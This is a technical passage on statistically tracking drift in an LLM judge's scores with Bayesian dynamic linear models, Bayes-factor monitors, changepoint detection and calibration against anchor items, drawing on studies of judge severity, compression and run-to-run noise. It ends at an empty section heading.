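The standard alarm for dynamic linear models comes from *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models* (West and Harrison, 1986), which extended an approach that West had introduced in a general setting. The scheme detects and rejects outliers and adapts the model to abrupt changes.

The monitor works on the standardised forecast error, which is the forecast error divided by its standard deviation:

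*u*ₜ = *e*ₜ/√*Q*ₜ.

If the model is right, these errors are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The monitor compares that standard model with an alternative that forecasts something different. The alternative needs no account of why the judge might have changed. The comparison is a Bayes factor, the probability density of the new reading under the standard model divided by its density under the alternative:

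*H*ₜ = *p*₀(*y*ₜ)/*p*₁(*y*ₜ).

Values below 1 favour the alternative. One possible alternative, which *Detection of Structural Change in Dynamic Linear Models* includes, shifts the location of the errors. If it gives them a mean of *h* instead of 0 and the same variance, the two Gaussian densities simplify to

log *H*ₜ = *h*²/2 − *hu*ₜ.

With *h* = 3 this is 4.5 − 3*u*ₜ. An error of 1.5 standard deviations is neutral, a smaller one supports the standard model, and a larger one counts against it. To look for a harsher judge, the team reverses the sign of the errors so lower scores give positive values of *u*, and it runs a second monitor to look for a more generous judge.

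A modest change may never produce one damning reading, so the scheme also accumulates evidence:

*L*ₜ = *H*ₜ × min(1, *L*ₜ₋₁).

While the recent evidence favours the alternative, *L* is below 1 and each new factor multiplies it. Once *L* rises above 1, the calculation restarts, so a long record of good forecasts cannot outweigh evidence of a new problem. The run length, *l*ₜ, is the number of readings since the last restart.

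In logarithms, with *h* = 3, the team subtracts 1.5 from each error, keeps a running total of the results, and restarts whenever the total falls below zero. Quality engineers use the same procedure and call it a cusum, short for cumulative sum. *A bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums* (Harrison and Veerapen, 1994) describes a one-sided cusum as essentially a sequence of sequential tests.

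Following the recommendations in West and Harrison's textbook, Chen, Irie and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data*, give a Bayes factor of 0.1 (a logarithm of −2.3) and a run length of 4 as example thresholds. On Harold Jeffreys's scale of evidence, a Bayes factor of 0.1 is the boundary between "substantial" and "strong" evidence against the standard model. With *h* = 3, a single error of 2.27 standard deviations reaches this threshold. The 133-point drop gives a log Bayes factor of about −33 on the first reading, so the alarm goes off immediately even though the estimate lags for months.

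### A smaller step can fade before the alarm

If the new version is only 19 points harsher, the first expected error is 1.8 standard deviations, and it shrinks by 9.5% a week as the filter adapts. The table shows the average path with *h* = 3.

| Week after the step | Expected error (standard deviations) | Expected log *H* | Cumulative log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
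| 2 | 1.64 | −0.41 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 1.48 | +0.06 | −1.27 |
| 4 | 1.34 | +0.48 | −0.79 |
| 5 | 1.21 | +0.86 | +0.08 |

The evidence against the standard model is strongest in the second week, at −1.3, which does not reach the alarm threshold of −2.3 or even a more lenient one of −2. By the fifth week the evidence favours the standard model again, although the judge is still 19 points harsher than it was and the estimate reflects only 39% of the change.

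Real readings scatter around this path, and the scatter often triggers an alarm. The first reading has a 32% chance of reaching −2.3, and the chance of an alarm within three weeks is roughly two in three. If the monitor misses a step of this size in the first few weeks, it is less likely to detect it later.

The run-length rule can still detect a change that the first check misses. On the average path, *L* stays below 1 for the first three weeks, so the run length reaches 4 in the fourth week and triggers an alarm.

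A less extreme alternative, *h* = 1, would suit this step better. Its expected cumulative log Bayes factor reaches −2.4 in the second week and −7.3 by the thirteenth, but it also raises more false alarms. For an unchanged judge whose errors fit the model, the −2.3 threshold alone gives a false alarm about once in 28 weeks with *h* = 1 and once in 40 weeks with *h* = 3, counting both directions. The run-length limit of 4 also becomes useless, because about one fresh start in ten would reach it by chance with *h* = 1, compared with about one in 460 with *h* = 3.

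The alternative can instead have the same mean and a larger variance. Chen, Irie and colleagues build theirs this way, by lowering the discount factor for one step. This covers changes in both directions with one test. It also helps when the slope changes. Compression produces errors of opposite sign on good and bad anchors, so a cusum of raw errors across the batch cancels out. A wider forecast accommodates errors of either sign. (Multiplying each error by the anchor's centred label *x* before adding also prevents the cancellation, and tests for a slope change directly.)

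The extra breadth reduces sensitivity. If the alternative triples the forecast standard deviation, a single error must reach 2.8 standard deviations to pass the threshold, up from 2.27. For the 19-point step, the expected cumulative log Bayes factor falls to −1.8, still short of the threshold.

Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models*, studied how much the verdict depends on this choice. They form the alternative by raising the prior distribution to a power between 0 and 1, which flattens it, and they prove that the choice of power can change whether an observation counts as an outlier. If the alternative is flat enough, it assigns so little probability to any one reading that even a surprising reading favours the standard model.

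One of their remedies is to calibrate the test. The team first picks an acceptable probability of rejecting the standard model when it is true, and derives the threshold from the distribution of the Bayes factor. It then chooses the power that gives the desired chance of detecting a real outlier. This is better than using the textbook threshold of 0.1, but it controls the error rate of only one test, and a monitor runs a test every week.

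### Faster adaptation weakens detection

The 19-point step becomes harder to detect because the filter adjusts its estimate to the same readings that should have revealed it. A team could make the filter adapt more slowly or more quickly, but either change would make it worse at one of the two tasks. The table varies the assumed weekly step and keeps *V* at 100 and *h* at 3.

| Typical weekly step (√*W*) | Gain | Weeks to absorb half of a step | First expected error after a 19-point step | Lowest expected log Bayes factor |
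|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 70 | 1.9 | −13.6 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 7 | 1.8 | −1.3 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 2 | 1.5 | above 0 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.2 | above 0 |

The slowest filter hardly adapts, so the evidence of a change keeps growing for almost six months and, on the average path, passes −2.3 in the third week. The filter's estimate is useless in the meantime. The two fastest filters catch up within weeks, but on average the step never counts as evidence of a change. They model a judge that moves 5 or 10 points every week, so a shift of 19 points is ordinary.

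One solution is to use the filter only for the estimate and to base the alarm on a comparison of each batch with a frozen baseline, such as the judge's average gap over its first year. If that baseline is precise, a 19-point step produces an expected error of 1.9 standard deviations every week, and the cumulative log Bayes factor reaches −2.4 after two weeks. However, a judge that drifts by about 1 point a week will typically be 7 points from its baseline after a year. The monitor will eventually flag that drift too, and the team will look for an update that never happened.

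### After the alarm

A single extreme reading might mean that the provider has replaced the judge, or that something went wrong with one batch, such as a fault that cut off half the responses. The forecast error is the same in both cases, and only the next reading can distinguish them.

The scheme that Chen, Irie and colleagues set out deals with this in two ways.

- If the latest reading alone passes the threshold, the software leaves it out of the estimate as a possible outlier. It also widens the prior for the next reading, in case the change is real.
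- If only the accumulated evidence passes the threshold, or the run length reaches its limit, the software keeps the latest reading, widens the prior before updating on it and resets the monitor.

They demonstrated the scheme on half-minute counts of visitors moving between sections of the Fox News website. In the series from the home page to world news, a surge at around 23 to 25 minutes triggered three interventions. The run length triggered two later interventions, at about 32.5 and 48 minutes, which suggested gradual drift. The forecasts adapted well after each intervention, but the authors call this a rather extreme example. Nobody knew the true times of change, so the demonstration can't show how often the scheme missed changes or raised false alarms.

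The widened prior also has to be about as wide as the jumps that the team thinks possible. In the Fox News models, the baseline discount factor dropped to 0.1 from a value between 0.9 and 0.99. For the invented judge, dividing the prior variance by 0.1 raises the forecast standard deviation only from 10.5 to about 14, because most of the forecast variance is noise in the reading. After a 133-point drop, the second reading would still be more than nine standard deviations from its forecast. If the software treated that reading as another outlier, the estimate would not move.

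### Raising the state variance at an update

Suppose a team knows that an update has happened and expects the new version to differ from the old one by about 100 points in either direction. It can add 100², or 10,000, to that week's state variance without waiting for an alarm. This raises the gain from 0.095 to 0.99, so the estimate reflects almost all of a 133-point drop after one reading.

The drawback is a less precise estimate, because the filter has in effect discarded the earlier readings. The standard deviation of the estimate rises from 3.1 to 10 points. It falls to 7.1 after the second reading and takes ten readings to fall to about 3.6. If the update changed nothing, the team has lost this precision for no benefit.

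Scoring more anchors that week can recover some of the lost precision. With four times as many anchors and independent noise, the standard deviation after the update is 5 points instead of 10.

The same intervention works for a suspected update, for example after users start complaining that a model behaves differently. But a team that intervenes at every rumour keeps the filter permanently close to its starting state. As a compromise, the team can add 20², or 400, which raises the gain to 0.80. That still corrects most of a large jump, but the rest takes a few more readings.

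### Mixtures of quiet and jump regimes

A mixture automates the decision by running two versions of the update each week, one with the usual small step variance and one with a large one, and weighting them by how well each predicted the reading. The idea goes back to Harrison and Stevens in the 1970s. West's *Publications & Manuscripts* lists a 1983 application to kidney transplant patients under the name "multi-process Kalman filter". Gordon (1986), in *Modelling and monitoring of medical time series*, extended Harrison and Stevens's framework to monitoring individual patients, where the aim was also to detect an abrupt change as soon as possible.

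For the invented judge, we assume a 1% prior probability of a jump each week and a standard deviation of 100 points for the jump's size. The effective gain then depends on the size of the error.

- After an error of 133 points, a jump is practically certain and the estimate moves 99% of the way.
- After an error of 39 points, quiet and jump are equally likely and the estimate moves 54% of the way.
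- After an error of 19 points, the probability of a jump falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the estimate moves about 10% of the way, much as before.

The last result arises because a regime built for changes of around 100 points gives little probability to a change of 19, even though 19 points is a larger error than usual. Billio and colleagues describe this effect for very flat alternatives. If jumps have a standard deviation of 20 points instead, the same error raises the probability of a jump, though only to 1.7%. A team could include small and large jumps as separate regimes, but it would then have to choose more numbers without much data.

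Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Each week may or may not have contained a jump, so the number of possible histories doubles with every reading and passes 1,000 after ten weeks. Software therefore merges similar histories into a single Gaussian after one or two readings. This keeps the calculation fast, but it makes the estimated date of a jump less precise and discards some of the evidence for small jumps, which only become clear over several readings.

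### Online changepoint detection

In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) replaced gradual movement with a series of stable runs. The level stays constant within each run, then shifts at a changepoint to a new level unrelated to the old one.

The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible length of the current run. When a reading arrives, it does the following.

1. For each possible run length, it calculates how probable the reading is, using only the data since that run began.
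2. It multiplies the old probability of that run length by this figure and by 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the expected number of readings between changes. This is the case in which the run continues.
3. It takes the same products with 1/λ in place of 1 − 1/λ and adds them up. This is the case in which the run ends and a new one begins.
4. It rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The current estimate is an average over the possible run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

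This treats the 19-point step differently from an adapting filter. Suppose the invented judge has been stable for 52 weekly readings, λ is 100, and a new level could be anywhere within about 100 points of the old one. The readings then drop by exactly 19 points. The table compares the hypothesis of a change at the true date with the hypothesis of no change.

| Readings since the step | Probability of a change |
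|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 6 | 88% |

Evidence of a change builds up because the old run has a fixed level, and a few new readings hardly move an average of 52 old ones. A 133-point drop is clear on the first reading. Once a change is clear, the estimate depends almost entirely on the readings since the change.

These assumptions seem more suitable than Gaussian steps for a pinned judge that its provider occasionally replaces. But if successive versions of a judge tend to score alike, treating the new level as unrelated to the old one discards useful information. And if the judge also drifts slowly, no fixed level fits for long, so the method may report a series of small changes instead of one gradual movement. Adams and MacKay's algorithm lets users substitute another model within each run. A local-level model with a very small step variance would allow slow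 drift between jumps, although it would bring back some of the fading.

The exact algorithm's memory and computing time per reading grow with the length of the series. Dropping run lengths whose total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001 solves this, though weekly anchor scores need very little memory or computing time even without it.

Adams and MacKay tested their method on three real series. The one most like a judge's average gap is a set of 4,050 nuclear magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, where the level jumps as the drill enters a new layer of rock. With λ set to 250, the estimated run length fell to zero at times that matched the visible jumps well. They judged the match by looking at a chart and didn't report detection delays or false-alarm rates.

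### Heavy-tailed steps

Another fix keeps the dynamic model but changes the distribution of its steps. Under Gaussian steps with a standard deviation of 1 point, a jump of 100 points is effectively impossible, so the filter treats most of a 133-point error as noise. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, a step of at least 100 points has a probability of about two in a million, which is far larger than the probability of Gaussian noise 12 or 13 standard deviations from its mean. A jump is therefore the more probable explanation under the posterior, and the estimate moves with it.

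A Student-t variable is a Gaussian variable whose variance is itself random. Each week's step has its own variance, which is usually small and occasionally very large, so the team doesn't have to list regimes or guess when changes will happen. The team still has to choose the degrees of freedom, and a year or two of readings with at most one jump will provide little evidence for that choice.

The larger drawback is computational, because the simple formulas for the gain and variance no longer apply. Lopes notes that the distributions needed for updating non-Gaussian dynamic models usually have no closed form. Simulation can approximate them, but two runs on the same data may give slightly different answers, and the team can no longer calculate the filter's precision before collecting any scores.

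To follow sudden jumps, the model should use a heavy-tailed distribution for the steps in the judge's underlying level, but not for the measurement noise. With heavy-tailed noise, the model can treat an extreme reading as an outlier instead of a jump. If both distributions have heavy tails, the first reading after a model update could be either one, and a second reading is needed to tell which.

### Why repeated looks at an interval give false alarms

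A simpler alarm would go off whenever a weekly reading falls outside its 95% forecast interval. If the model is exactly right, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 52 independent weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. A team that monitors ten rubrics separately would average one false alarm every two weeks.

Repeatedly checking the credible interval for the judge's level has the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose the judge never changes and its true gap is zero. The team averages all the readings so far and raises an alarm when the 95% interval excludes zero. Successive averages share most of their data, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still reaches 14% after five checks, 32% after fifty and 37% after a hundred. It approaches certainty if the team never stops checking.

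A 95% credible interval contains the current level with 95% probability, given the prior and the data, but it doesn't control how often a team that keeps checking an unchanged judge will raise an alarm. This problem is worse in a dynamic linear model because the prior gives no probability to an unchanged judge. With any positive step variance, the level moves every week in the model. An interval that excludes last month's level shows that the level has probably moved by more than a negligible amount, which was already likely to some degree under the prior.

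If the standard model is correct and the team multiplies the Bayes factors from a date fixed in advance, without restarting, the chance that the product ever falls to 0.1 is at most 10%, however often the team checks. The restarts in West and Harrison's monitor remove this guarantee, because each restart creates another opportunity for a false alarm. For a monitor that checks for change in one direction and uses only the threshold to raise an alarm, the average time to a false alarm is still at least one divided by the threshold, or ten readings at a threshold of 0.1.

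For the invented judge with *h* = 3, the actual average time to a false alarm is about 80 weeks. To guarantee an average of five years from the bound alone, the team would need a threshold of 1/260, whose natural log is −5.6, and a 19-point step would be even less likely to reach it. These figures assume independent, correctly scaled Gaussian forecast errors. E-processes are meant to control false alarms under weaker assumptions.

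## Experiments on an unchanged judge: is the line straight and the noise independent?

The filter and its alarms both rely on the observation equation, in which each score is a point on a straight line plus independent Gaussian noise. Researchers can test this equation on an unchanged judge by having it score many labelled items, or the same items many times, and examining the residuals from the line.

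### When a straight line stops improving

Morandi compared a static Bayesian line with a neural flow, a small neural network that can bend the score scale into any smooth curve, using 1,700 model answers from the public collection UltraFeedback. Morandi fitted each method to 100 or 1,500 anchors, then used it to correct the judge's 1-to-5 scores on the same 200 held-out answers. The last column of the table shows a divergence between the distributions of corrected and reference scores, which is zero if the two distributions match.

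| Correction | Anchors | Error in the average | Mean absolute error per item | Correlation with reference | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

With 100 anchors, the line had already halved the error per item, and adding 1,400 more did not reduce it further. A line has only an offset and a slope, so once those are estimated, more anchors cannot remove the error caused by the bend in the true relation. In this experiment, that error was up to about 0.18 points at a given score. The flow could fit the bend, so it kept improving as anchors were added.

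The line's better divergence at 100 anchors is less certain than it looks in the table. Morandi repeated the line's part of the experiment with fifty random draws of the data, and the line's average divergence at 100 anchors was 0.060, about the same as the flow's single result. Morandi did not repeat the flow's part. The line's error per item again hardly depended on the number of anchors (0.387 and 0.384).

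Morandi used a synthetic judge in this experiment, computing its scores from the reference ratings with a formula that included a bend, a bonus for some wordy answers and random noise. The reference ratings were themselves averages of GPT-4 ratings, not human ones. The experiment shows the harm a bend would do, but not whether real judges have one.

A bend also makes the slope depend on the choice of anchors. Leaving aside the wordiness bonus, the synthetic judge's curve has a slope of 1.21 at a label of 3 and 0.89 at labels of 1 and 5. If a team replaced its extreme anchors with middling ones, the estimated slope would rise even though the judge had not changed. But if the anchors stay the same, each one lies off the line by the same amount in every round, so the bend distorts the corrected scores but largely cancels out of comparisons over time.

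### Severity and compression in real judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) reports the most thorough test of real judges. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Twelve language models from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's secondary-school exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays, in four sets of 350, that two trained raters had each scored. All twelve models are older than today's leading ones.

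The judges differed widely in severity. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. On the English sets, the judges' spread was 15–33% of the score range, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores on the Portuguese essays was between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant offset doesn't change a correlation, so a team that checks only correlation will miss most of the difference between these judges.

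The offset also depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese scoring guide, the judges kept nearly the same order of severity (rank correlation 0.89). Rewording the English guide changed the order much more (0.56).

The judges also seemed to compress their scores. They averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. But noise in the human labels would flatten the slope even if the judges didn't compress their scores, so it may explain part of this pattern.

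Sunkavalli used the English sets to remove this effect, grouping essays by one rater's score and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. In two of the four sets, all eleven judges were still relatively harsher on better essays. This compression was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth, which consists of long narratives. A team therefore cannot assume that its judge compresses scores, or that a slope estimated on other material will apply.

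*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports slopes from 0.29 to 0.44 for judges scoring essays from the ELLIPSE collection. Label noise lowers these slopes too, but it does not fully account for them, because a judge with only one human rater's noise would have had a slope above 0.50. The Gemini judge scored essays in the lowest quality band 0.59 levels too low on average, and those in the highest band 1.09 levels too low.

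Compression alone is consistent with the observation equation. A judge that is increasingly harsh on better work has a slope below 1, and the dynamic linear model tracks that slope. The simpler local-level model cannot represent compression because it tracks only the average gap. A straight line fails only if the judge's harshness grows at an uneven rate along the scale.

### How much error calibration removes

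Sunkavalli also tested different corrections on 400 held-out Portuguese essays, using 100 others as anchors. The figures are root-mean-square errors averaged over the twelve judges.

| Correction | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average gap | 160 |
| Linear | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 178 |

Equipercentile calibration, like the method of Subasic and colleagues, matches the judge's score distribution to the human one, so it can follow a bend. Its poor result need not mean that the relation is straight. Sunkavalli attributes the result to overfitting, but the spread of the human scores and their correlation with the judge's explain it more simply. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the average correlation between judge and human is 0.515. If the relation were perfectly straight, the expected errors would be as follows.

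- A regression line, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, would have an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or 154 points.
- A rule that matches the two distributions, with no such pull, would have an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or 177 points.

These are almost exactly the errors that Sunkavalli found. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the relation bends. A modest bend would also be hard to detect with 100 anchors and labels this noisy.

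The table also shows that a good calibration line can do little for a single essay. Giving every essay the human average would produce an error of 180 points. The uncorrected judges did worse than that, and the linear correction did only 26 points better. Most of the gain came from removing the offset, and ten anchors were enough to reduce the error to 167. Sunkavalli could not reliably distinguish the offset correction from the linear one.

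### The same essay, the same error

The leftover error would be harmless for tracking if it were independent from one score to the next. Sunkavalli had every judge score every essay three times, so this can be checked. The analysis splits the variance of the scores into components, two of which describe the noise left in a judge's scores after accounting for the judge's general severity and the essay's general quality.

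- The judge-by-essay component is 3,471. It measures how far a particular judge consistently over- or under-scores a particular essay.
- The replication component is 1,877. It measures how much the score changes when the same judge scores the same essay again.

The observation equation puts both into *v*ₜ and treats the total, 5,348, as new noise in every score. But the larger part comes back whenever the same essay does. The correlation between two residuals of one judge on one essay is

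3,471 / (3,471 + 1,877) = 0.65,

where the model assumes zero.

Suppose a team scores 20 anchors ten times each. If all 200 scores had independent noise, the judge's average level would have a standard deviation of √(5,348/200), or 5.2 points. In fact the ten scorings average out only the replication noise, and the variance is

3,471/20 + 1,877/200 = 183,

which gives a standard deviation of 13.5 points. The model understates the uncertainty by a factor of 2.6. Scoring the anchors a thousand times would still leave a standard deviation of 13.2 points, because only more anchors can reduce the first term.

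For changes over time, the error goes the other way. The table gives the standard deviation of the difference between two such rounds.

| Quantity | Assuming independent noise | With repeated item errors |
|---|---|---|
| Level in one round | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Change, same 20 anchors in both rounds | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Change, 20 new anchors in the second round | 7.3 | 19.1 |

When both rounds use the same anchors, the error specific to each essay appears in both averages and cancels in the difference between them. A team that assumes independence will therefore be too confident about how severe its judge is and not confident enough about whether the judge has changed. Replacing the anchors every round prevents this cancellation and makes a change more than four times as hard to measure.

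The correlation of 0.65 is probably too low for a team that tracks the gap between judge and label, because it covers only errors peculiar to one judge. The gap also contains the frozen error in the human label and any disagreement with humans that the judges share, and both recur in every round. After Sunkavalli subtracted the average gap, the remaining error was 160 points, more than the 73 points that the two components explain. On that basis, the correlation between repeated gaps is about 0.93, and the uncertainty about the level is 3.1 times what the independent model gives.

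### Adding item effects to the model

The natural repair gives each anchor its own constant, called an item effect:

*y*ᵢₜ = αₜ + βₜ*x*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢₜ

Here *i* labels the anchor, *u*ᵢ is this judge's consistent deviation from the line on that anchor, and *v*ᵢₜ is the noise that is new each time. In the filter, each *u*ᵢ is an extra coefficient with a step variance of zero. The item effects need a constraint, such as summing to zero, because otherwise they cannot be distinguished from the offset.

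If the line were known, the first score on an anchor would reduce the standard deviation of its item effect from 59 points to 35, and ten scores would reduce it to 13. This matters most in Li's one-anchor-at-a-time design, because the filter can then compare each anchor with its own history. The item effect also includes any deviation of the calibration curve from a straight line at that anchor.

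When every round uses the whole set, the team can get much of the benefit without extra coefficients if it sets *V* correctly. The invented judge in the earlier sections had fifty anchors and a weekly noise variance of 100, close to the 107 that Sunkavalli's two components imply if all the noise is new each week. But with fixed anchors, only the replication part is new, and its variance is 1,877/50, or about 38. The lower variance changes the filter as follows.

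| | *V* = 100 | *V* = 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 0.095 | 0.15 |
| Forecast standard deviation | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| First expected error after a 19-point step | 1.8 standard deviations | 2.9 standard deviations |

With *h* = 3, the step that tended to fade before the alarm went off now exceeds the threshold, on average, at its first reading. But the standard deviation of the estimated level is about 8.7 points instead of 3.1 once it includes the uncertainty from having only fifty anchors.

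A team that estimates *V* from week-to-week forecast errors will automatically get a value close to the smaller one. Using the scatter of scores around the line within a single batch instead gives the larger value, which makes the monitor needlessly insensitive.

Item effects are specific to a judge, so a replacement judge may have different ones. Across the version changes Sunkavalli studied, paired score differences varied more than replication noise alone would explain. When a new version arrives, the filter should therefore widen the uncertainty on both the item effects and the line.

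### Several scores from one impression

Many judges return several sub-scores in one response, and a team may be tempted to count each as a separate reading. Raters of essays, human or not, often let a general impression colour every sub-score, which psychologists call a halo effect. Among Sunkavalli's judges, the residuals of the five Portuguese sub-scores had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 by judge. (Whether this exceeds the halo of trained human raters is unclear, since two comparisons in the study pointed in opposite directions.)

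With a correlation of 0.26 between sub-scores, the variance of the average of five is 1 + 4 × 0.26, or about 2, times what it would be if they were independent. Ten sub-scores from one response carry roughly as much information about a shared shift as three independent ones. This weakens the case for pooling rubrics, since the pooled model treats each sub-score as an independent observation.

Asking for each sub-score in a separate call lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 when Sunkavalli tried it with six cheaper judges on 125 essays, but it takes five times as many calls. A cheaper option is to keep the single call and model the correlation by replacing the single variance *V* with a covariance matrix for the sub-scores.

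### Variation between identical calls

Part of the replication noise comes from the temperature, which Sunkavalli set to 0.7. Lowering it to zero reduced replication variance by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average severity by more than 9 points.

Other experiments found similar reductions. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation per item was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

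*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports an apparent exception. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 structured physics questions, and its average error hardly changed between temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. With no model solution to refer to, the error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 of the available marks. But a little random variation adds almost nothing to errors that are already large, so the judge could have been noticeably less repeatable at 0.8 without much change in its average error.

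Lowering the temperature makes repeated scores more correlated, because it reduces the new noise in each run but leaves the item effects in place. If it halved the replication variance in Sunkavalli's data, the correlation between repeated residuals would rise from 0.65 to 0.79. Re-scoring the same anchors would then reveal changes more clearly but add even less information about the level. Many teams can no longer choose the temperature anyway.

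A judge's verdict on the same input can vary even at a temperature of zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs through Google's cloud platform, with the temperature at zero and the model version fixed. The judges chose the better of two answers or called a tie. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict differed between two runs 4.9% of the time. Across judges and benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard, to 9.7%.

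Across ten runs, Gemini's verdict changed on only about one item in eight, and on those items any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A single noise variance *V* for all anchors is therefore inaccurate for individual items, though the noise largely averaged out over the full benchmark. Ayyagari notes that the platform may have returned some stored answers instead of running the judge again. If so, the true disagreement rates are higher, and an anchor monitor could keep receiving the old judge's scores for a time after an update.

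The remaining variation probably comes from how providers run models. They process many customers' requests together, and the make-up of each batch can change the order of arithmetic operations and therefore the rounding. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, found that variation at zero temperature disappeared for three of four models run locally, but some remained in a hosted model. Some software avoids this dependence on the batch, but it runs more slowly.

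These rounding differences should affect each call separately. An error shared by all the anchors in a round would be a more serious threat to the model, because adding anchors cannot average it out. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such an error by giving a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average score and spanned 14% of the scale from peak to trough. They suspect that providers take shortcuts that lower quality when demand is high, but did not test this.

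GPT-4o was solving a single problem in that experiment, not grading, and that problem may be unusually sensitive. *GardenBench* (2026), which tests models on the same tasks every day, also reports daily fluctuations in August 2026, pronounced for two DeepSeek models and mild for Claude Opus 5. These fluctuations could come from changes in the models or just from noise in the daily samples. Sunkavalli's variance components do not include one for the time of scoring, so the size of any shared error in judges is unknown.

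A team can easily guard against daily and weekly cycles by scoring the anchors at the same hour on the same weekday. A cycle then adds the same amount to every reading, so it doesn't affect the changes between readings. The estimated level will still be off for scores the judge gives at other times. Spreading the calls over the week fixes that, but each reading then takes longer.

### Scores with few values and a ceiling

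Judges' scores can take only certain values, so their errors cannot be exactly Gaussian. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports the most extreme case, in which models graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written justifications engaged with the scoring guide. If such a judge becomes slightly stricter, most anchors will keep the same score, and a few near the boundary between the two scores will drop from 7.5 to 3.5.

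Ceilings are more common. In Ayyagari's runs on MT-Bench, a benchmark scored from 1 to 10, the average score was 9.58, so it could rise by at most 0.42 if the judge became more generous.

Even the choice of numerical scale can change a judge's scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical scales and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On the other scales, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the scale from 0 to 5. On Arena-Hard, the average fell from 97.4 to 89.9 when the scale ran from 0.74 to 1.48. Some of the individual differences would have occurred on a second run with the same scale, but the shifts in the averages suggest that the judge does not form one precise assessment and then convert it to the scale it is given. A team that changes its scale should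 therefore fit a new line.

An ordered logistic model shows what a limited scale does to the observation equation. The judge's opinion of an answer is a position on a hidden scale, φ, plus random noise, and cutpoints divide that scale into the scores from 1 to 5. The probability of a score of *j* or less is

1 / (1 + e^−(*c*ⱼ − φ)),

where *c*ⱼ is the cutpoint between *j* and *j* + 1. Suppose the cutpoints are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and an update makes the judge stricter by exactly one unit on the hidden scale for every answer.

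| Anchor | φ before | Average score before | Average score after | Change | Standard deviation of one score before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 0 | 3.00 | 2.52 | −0.48 | 0.91 |
| Good | 4 | 4.68 | 4.36 | −0.32 | 0.59 |
| Excellent | 6 | 4.94 | 4.86 | −0.08 | 0.26 |

The judge has become stricter with every answer by the same amount, but the middling anchor's average score falls six times as far as the excellent one's. A straight line through these anchors would become steeper, and the team would wrongly conclude that the judge now distinguishes more sharply between good and middling answers.

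The noise also depends on the anchor, and it is lopsided near the ceiling. An excellent anchor scores below 5 about once in 21 scorings. Under a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, a score of 4 or lower would occur about once in 6,000 scorings. A monitor that assumed Gaussian noise and scored one such anchor at a time would therefore count an ordinary 4 as strong evidence that the judge had changed.

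Averaging over a batch reduces this problem, because the average of fifty independent errors is close to Gaussian even when the individual errors are not. Averaging doesn't correct the uneven shifts, but choosing anchors with scores away from the ends of the scale helps. Anchors near a boundary between two scores are the most sensitive to small changes, but also the noisiest.

### Models for pass rates and ordered scores

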